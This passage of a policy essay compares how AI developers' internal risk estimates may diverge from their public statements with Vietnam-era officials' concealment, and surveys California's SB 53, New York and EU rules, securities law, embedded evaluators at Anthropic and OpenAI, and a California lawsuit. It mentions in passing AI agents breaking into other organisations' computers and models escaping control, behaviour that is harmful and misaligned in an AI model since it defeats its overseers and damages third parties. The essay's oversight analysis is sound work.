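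Outsiders cannot settle this without the company's records. But a firing can silence other people even if it was justified, because they may not know what rule the person broke. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that conduct that was normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal, which left everyone else guessing what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

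AI researchers nevertheless have more bargaining power than Johnson's officials did. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of the July letter. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports on internal messages from another dispute that year, in which staff prevailed over the company's president, Greg Brockman. Companies compete for skilled researchers and would find it hard to replace several hundred at once. Researchers who object can also move to a rival company, an option that Pentagon analysts who objected to the war did not have.

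### Exit agreements and shares

People who had worked on Vietnam often stayed quiet after they left because they hoped to keep their security clearances. OpenAI had a more direct way of keeping former staff quiet. In a May 2024 Vox article quoted by Willison, Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (the shares they had already earned), which for many employees was probably worth millions of dollars. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) reproduces a clause that required them to keep the terms confidential "now and forever".

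The secrecy made the agreement more misleading. If people had known about it, they could have given less weight to the silence of former employees. Instead, they couldn't tell who had left in alarm and signed from who had left content.

Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* records that he apologised for the clause and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". According to Business Insider, Vox then published company documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known, including one from April 2023 with his signature. Executives sign many documents they have not read closely, so the signature does not prove that he knew about the clause. In a 2025 court declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, former OpenAI researcher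 Todor Markov said that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices and how involved he was in them (Fortune, 2025). This remains an allegation, and Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

OpenAI changed course within a week of the first article. On 23 May it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reported that Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company for this but warned that employees might still fear being fired or sued.

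Hilton was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who published an open letter in June 2024. They wrote that AI companies had "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do and how well their protective measures worked, and could not be relied on to share it voluntarily. All the current OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. Two years later, Leo Gao and other OpenAI staff put their names to much blunter warnings while still working there. The end of the exit agreements may have helped, though by then senior executives were signing the same letter, which made signing much safer.

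The 2024 letter also argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Employees share those incentives when they own part of the company. By June 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold about $14 billion of shares, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026). Darth Sahara's *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI bought back nearly $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. Both companies were also preparing to go public.

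Someone with $5 million in unsold shares loses $500,000 if a frightening disclosure lowers the price by a tenth. Even an honest person in that position may be slower to believe bad news or to write it down. Selling shares weakens this pressure, because people who have cashed out have less to lose by leaving or speaking out. The 2026 sales may therefore have made some employees more candid and others, who were waiting for the stock market listing, more careful. McNamara had many reasons for his silence, but he did not stand to make a fortune if the public stayed hopeful about the war.

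### When officials punish candour

Diplomats became more cautious about Vietnam because of what had happened to their predecessors who reported frankly from China. AI companies have also seen officials respond harshly to bad news. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, responded to Hubinger's warning about extinction by calling for a halt to Anthropic's share sale. Nolan reported that by early October the Federal Trade Commission was investigating safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, and California's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena. The subpoena was part of an inquiry into security incidents and risks, so it is weak evidence that officials were punishing candour. A company lawyer could still conclude that staff should put less in writing.

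Staying silent can also hurt a company, as when OpenAI drew heavy criticism for disclosing incidents late. Suppose disclosing a problem does a company 10 units of harm, and being caught hiding it does 50. Hiding it is then the better choice for the company only if the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. When an agent breaks into another organisation's computers, it leaves evidence there that somebody may find. A safety team's risk estimate leaves no evidence outside the company. The same political pressure should therefore suppress estimates and doubts much more than incidents, and outsiders will find that suppression harder to notice.

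Johnson's government spread the good news about the war and could punish anyone who contradicted it. AI developers, by contrast, are separate from the government, which is divided over AI. The Trump administration thought slowing AI development was dangerous, but many legislators welcomed warnings about the risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Senator Ted Cruz, one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted guardrails.

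A company can also have the reverse of McNamara's gap and sound more worried in public than it acts in private. According to Axios, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and elsewhere.

### Where the comparison with Vietnam breaks down

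A company can dismiss or sue an employee who reveals its secrets, but it cannot classify them. Ellsberg faced a long prison sentence, while Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their letter about a week after losing their jobs. Rank also matters less than it did. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became national news even though he was a junior employee who, as Axios noted, had been there only four months. In the 1960s, a government analyst of similar rank would have needed a newspaper to print his views, and probably documents to be believed.

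Rival companies can expose one another. The CIA and the Systems Analysis office both challenged MACV, but they all worked for Johnson, so their disputes stayed largely secret. AI developers, by contrast, test competitors' models and publish the results when it suits them. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic reported that its model behaved better than those of other developers. Such comparisons are self-serving, but competitors can repeat the tests and reply.

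Outsiders can also test models once they are on sale, whereas few Americans could have spent a night in a contested hamlet to check its official rating. *SayDo*, for example, covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. But developers work with new models for weeks before the public sees them, and have early training results months ahead, as Axios points out. A gap is therefore most likely to concern unreleased models.

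There is no past record from which to estimate the greatest dangers from AI, such as human extinction. Analysts in 1967, by contrast, could estimate how long attrition would take by comparing enemy losses with enemy replacements, and events later showed whose estimate was closer. Speaking to Perrigo, Gladstone report co-author Edouard Harris compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which surviving one pull of the trigger is little evidence that the next will be safe.

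A simple calculation supports him. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent. The chance of five safe years is 59 percent in the first case and 95 percent in the second, so after five safe years, the person should still give the higher figure a 38 percent chance of being right. An executive who privately believed 10 percent but publicly implied 1 percent could therefore go a long time without events contradicting the public figure. An executive who sincerely believed 1 percent could also look dishonest to colleagues who believed 10 percent.

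Johnson's officials gained little from frightening the public about the war, but AI developers can profit from alarm as well as from reassurance. Because people suspect them of doing so, even their sincere warnings are less useful. Brundage wrote in his 2024 resignation post that claims about AI's urgency are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". He hoped people would listen to him more once he worked elsewhere.

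## Rules and outside checks that could expose a gap

Several checks might have shown Americans what officials were telling one another about Vietnam, but each only partly worked. The CIA judged the war independently of the generals, but it reported to the President, so voters never saw its studies of the bombing. Senators could question McNamara, and in August 1967 he told them much of his view of the bombing but not his view of the Saigon government. Ellsberg's leak revealed much of the rest in June 1971, more than three years after McNamara had left the Pentagon.

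AI developers face rules that never applied to the Pentagon. Some state laws prohibit them from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, securities law punishes misleading filings, and outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of these checks are less than a year old, and some have not started.

### California's ban on misleading statements

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, addresses the gap most directly. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and may not mislead people about whether they are following it.

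The word "misleading" lets the ban cover omissions too. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Human extinction clearly meets the definition, but a company that misled people about a break-in costing $100 million would not breach this clause.

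The ban also exempts any statement that a developer made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances". Legislators added this exception late, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. In the invented example from earlier, the system card called the remaining risk acceptable when the safety team put the chance of a serious failure at 7 percent. If a serious failure meant a billion dollars of damage, California's attorney general could argue that the card was misleading by omission. The executives could reply that they had believed the card, because the summary they read described the risk only as "low but not negligible". A court would have to decide whether they were reasonable not to ask what "low" meant.

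The penalty is small, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The same late changes cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company the penalty applies to. If an honest statement would cost a developer $20 million in sales, the fine alone would not make honesty more profitable than lying, even if the state were certain to catch every lie. The law depends more on the embarrassment of a public lawsuit.

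SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, with each new model. They must assess the risk from models they use only internally as well, and send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain the summaries sent to the state, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. Another analysis, from the California Legislature, lists this exemption among the changes to the bill. State officials may therefore learn of a danger in an unreleased model while the public does not, much as Johnson saw CIA estimates that were kept from the public.

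Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions.

### Employees who go to the authorities

An employee who knows that a public statement is misleading can take the evidence to the attorney general. SB 53 protects "covered" employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's disclosure rules. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on their response.

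A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes Hubinger and Marks, who lead safety research at Anthropic, but perhaps not Coxon, who trained models. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The legislature removed contractors from the new protections before passing the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that late amendments weakened safeguards critics had sought.

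The law also protects employees only if they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or colleagues with power to investigate. Newspapers are not on the list, so the law would not protect someone who did what Ellsberg did. Outside evaluators are not on it either, which matters for Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with outside investigators. OpenAI called the conduct of the three researchers it fired a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers said that safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns.

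### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Like California's law, it bans false or misleading statements, and the ban covers every frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A National Law Review summary, apparently of the act before the amendment, describes a ban that named misleading "omissions" but applied only to documents produced under the act.

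New York is also creating an office within its financial regulator that can write further rules, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office could, for example, require companies to report their own estimates of risk without waiting for a new law.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that month in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI". The audits begin in 2028. Auditors will learn little about what staff believe if they are allowed to read only finished policies, but could learn a great deal from drafts and interviews with the people who wrote them.

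The European Union relies on regulators who see more than the public does. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including their reasons for accepting the risks that remain. They only have to publish summaries, and only where these would help people assess or reduce the risks. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving it "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. Because the Act covers "incomplete" information, the Commission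 can also fine a company for omissions, but only if it knows what to ask for.

### Misleading investors

A company that sells shares to the public faces older and heavier liability. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a prospectus misstated an important fact or left out a fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

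Much of what a developer writes about catastrophe is opinion, which is harder to challenge than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the company omits facts about how it was formed. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer. But the Court thought a company need not reveal that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved. The invented system card case, in which two of six safety researchers wanted to delay the release, falls somewhere between these examples.

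In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about Facebook, that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. The Supreme Court left that ruling in place. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its ability to measure alignment "may decline". If internal records showed that the decline was already serious when Anthropic filed, investors could use this argument against it. The anonymous accounts from November are not enough to show that it was.

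Securities law protects people who buy shares, and they can usually sue only once they have lost money, so a danger that has not yet caused a loss may stay hidden. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) points out that the prospectus describes harms as costs to Anthropic and says little about harm to everyone else. Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" to cover that harm. Such a statement would be easier to ignore than a prospectus if there were no legal penalty for misleading the people it addresses.

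### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The company wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to "close the gap" between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Сизов (2026) reports the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

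METR had already compared a private assessment with a public one. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risks from its models were low. In the public version, it wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

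Anthropic's best guess was the same in both versions, so the public one was not false. But it left out the company's uncertainty, so a reader would have been surer than Anthropic was that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two. McNamara made a similar cut in October 1966 when he dropped the word "somewhat", though he also left out several thousand words of bad news. METR found no comparable omission of bad news by Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It also thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

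METR's second report that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how far redaction can go. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative. METR had begun this work in August, before the new terms, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Readers could see METR's conclusions and where evidence was missing, but could not check the reasoning.

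Whether this is a real check depends partly on METR's independence. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has close social ties to people at AI companies and too few staff, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR had disclosed the social ties. But its published work suggests it is willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report.

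The objection that METR lacks an examiner's authority is harder to answer, because a bank cannot expel a government examiner, but Anthropic invited METR in and can presumably ask it to leave. If Anthropic did so after a critical report, the public would at least notice.

### Assessors at OpenAI

In September Sam Altman also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Their access is more limited than METR's at Anthropic.

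Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of some of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce's staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally and read models' unedited reasoning. But OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, can ask for redactions of non-public information, and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, where a gap is most likely. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside OpenAI's management will read them.

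Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that refusal.

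This rule protects OpenAI from an assessor who mistakes office gossip for fact. But often the only evidence of a researcher's private estimate of risk is what the researcher says, so an assessor can't establish it independently. OpenAI could decline to confirm that someone on its safety team expects a disaster, and readers would learn that it had declined to confirm something, but not what.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports two more limits. Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking in any depth with employees the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said none of the assessors can read Slack, where employees write to one another. The Pentagon Papers were convincing largely because the people who wrote them had read what officials wrote to one another. Korbak called Altman's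 promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable when publication would help an attacker use a flaw, but less reasonable when assessors find that a company's public claims are wrong, because the company can correct a claim in a day.

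### The first lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the same day that the company announced its assessors. The complaint accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety and of being a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in the state's Superior Court in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public "by knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring the public needed (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

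The court has not ruled on these allegations, but the state moved quickly. Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

The case could matter most for the documents it makes public. To show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", the state needs evidence of what the company's staff and executives knew, and much of that evidence is in internal messages and risk assessments. General Westmoreland's libel suit against CBS ended without a verdict, but it made public the cables, by then more than fifteen years old, in which his officers had resisted a higher count of the enemy. A settlement could keep OpenAI's records sealed.

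### What each check would catch

The table judges the checks by their current terms.

| Check | False statement | Misleading omission | Assessment never published | Belief never written down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans in California and, from 2027, New York | Yes, if about catastrophic risk | Sometimes; California excuses reasonable good faith | No | No |
| California's reports on internal use | Only if officials compare them with public claims | Same | State officials see a summary | No |
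| Employees' reports to the attorney general | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not necessarily in public | Yes, if someone comes forward |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Probably, on compliance | Possibly | Depends on what auditors may read | Unlikely |
| EU code and AI Act | Yes | Yes, if regulators ask | Regulators see reports on released models | No |
| Securities law | Yes, if it matters to investors | Yes, if it makes the filing misleading | Only through a lawsuit | Only through testimony |
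| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from redactions | Sometimes, in conversation |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Within each one's assignment | Same | Partly | Rarely |
| State lawsuits | Yes | Yes | Yes, but late | Only through testimony |

Several of these checks depend on one another. The attorney general cannot easily tell that a statement is misleading without evidence from an employee, an evaluator or a subpoena about what the company believed. An evaluator who finds a discrepancy has no power to punish the company for it. In the 1960s, the CIA could see that MACV's public figures were misleading, but it had no duty to tell anyone who could correct them.

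### Objections to disclosure

Companies that must disclose assessments may write fewer of them. Rusk avoided putting advice on paper even without a disclosure law. A safety team that expects to hear "10 percent" read aloud in court may write "low" instead. Chakravorti notes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which a cautious lawyer could take as a reason for staff to say less. A ban on misleading statements makes this worse if companies can comply by staying silent.

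AI staff have not gone silent so far. Hubinger and Marks posted their warnings eight months after SB 53 took effect. But both were giving personal opinions, so their posts are poor evidence of what teams now write in internal memos. SB 53's requirement that developers assess risks and report the results partly addresses the objection, but the law does not require them to estimate a probability. A regulator could require a probability estimate before any major release, along with the names of people who disagreed, and omitting the estimate would then be a breach.

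Disclosure can also reveal secrets. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details removed from METR's assessment were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If so, publishing them might increase the danger. This is a much weaker reason to withhold conclusions, because a rival learns nothing about how to build a model from its developer's estimate of a 7 percent chance of serious failure. Redaction rules could therefore let developers withhold methods but not estimates of risk.

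Not every outside review needs heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that, except where the report noted it, no information important to its conclusions had been redacted.

The third worry is that disclosures will be boilerplate, and there is good evidence for it. US securities rules already discourage risk warnings that could apply to any company, yet prospectuses contain dozens of pages of them. SB 53 lets a developer meet its duty with summaries inside a longer system card, and a sentence such as "we consider the remaining risk acceptable" counts as a summary. Someone with access to the underlying evidence can check such a claim, as METR did in May when it found that a staff survey could not support the conclusion Anthropic had drawn from it. Developers would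 also find it harder to rely on stock phrases if they had to give a number or explain what had changed since the previous model.

### Sealed forecasts

Most of the checks in the table do little to expose beliefs that nobody writes down. Developers could address this by asking for those beliefs regularly and publishing them later. Every three months, each senior executive and member of the safety staff would sign and date a short list of forecasts, such as the chance of a serious break-in by one of the company's models within a year. An outside custodian would keep the lists sealed and release them after, say, 18 months.

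The main benefit would be letting readers compare the safety staff's risk estimates with what the company was telling the public on the same date. If most of the staff had put the risk at 10 percent while the company called it negligible, readers could see the gap without waiting for a disaster. Executives would also know in advance that the comparison was coming. A company could use the same comparison to show that its public optimism had been sincere.

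The forecasts would also show who had judged the risks well, provided that they covered common events as well as rare ones. Suppose a company publicly implies that each of 40 possible minor incidents has a 5 percent chance of happening, while its researchers privately say 20 percent. The expected number of incidents is then two by the company's figure and eight by the researchers'. If the incidents are independent and eight happen, the company's figure is very hard to defend, because it puts the chance of eight or more at less than one in a thousand. Forecasts of extinction can't be tested this way, but a person's record on smaller dangers would be some guide to how far to trust them on larger ones.

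People may answer less candidly if they expect their colleagues to read their answers, or fear that a court will. The custodian could protect junior staff by publishing the spread of answers without names. It should probably still name executives, because they make the public statements. Legislators could bar the use of forecasts as evidence in private lawsuits, though this would make those suits harder to win. Someone outside the company should write the questions and count the answers. METR criticized Anthropic's survey for, among other things, a small sample, poor framing and answer options that were too coarse, and a forecasting scheme could easily have the same faults.

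On 30 November 1965, McNamara told Johnson there was about an even chance that the war would reach only a bloodier stand-off by early 1967. Under an 18-month disclosure rule, Americans would have read those odds at the end of May 1967, nearly six months before Westmoreland told them that the end was coming into view. A wartime government could object that Hanoi would read them too and hold out longer. That objection doesn't apply to AI developers, who have no such enemy to encourage by revealing that their staff are worried.
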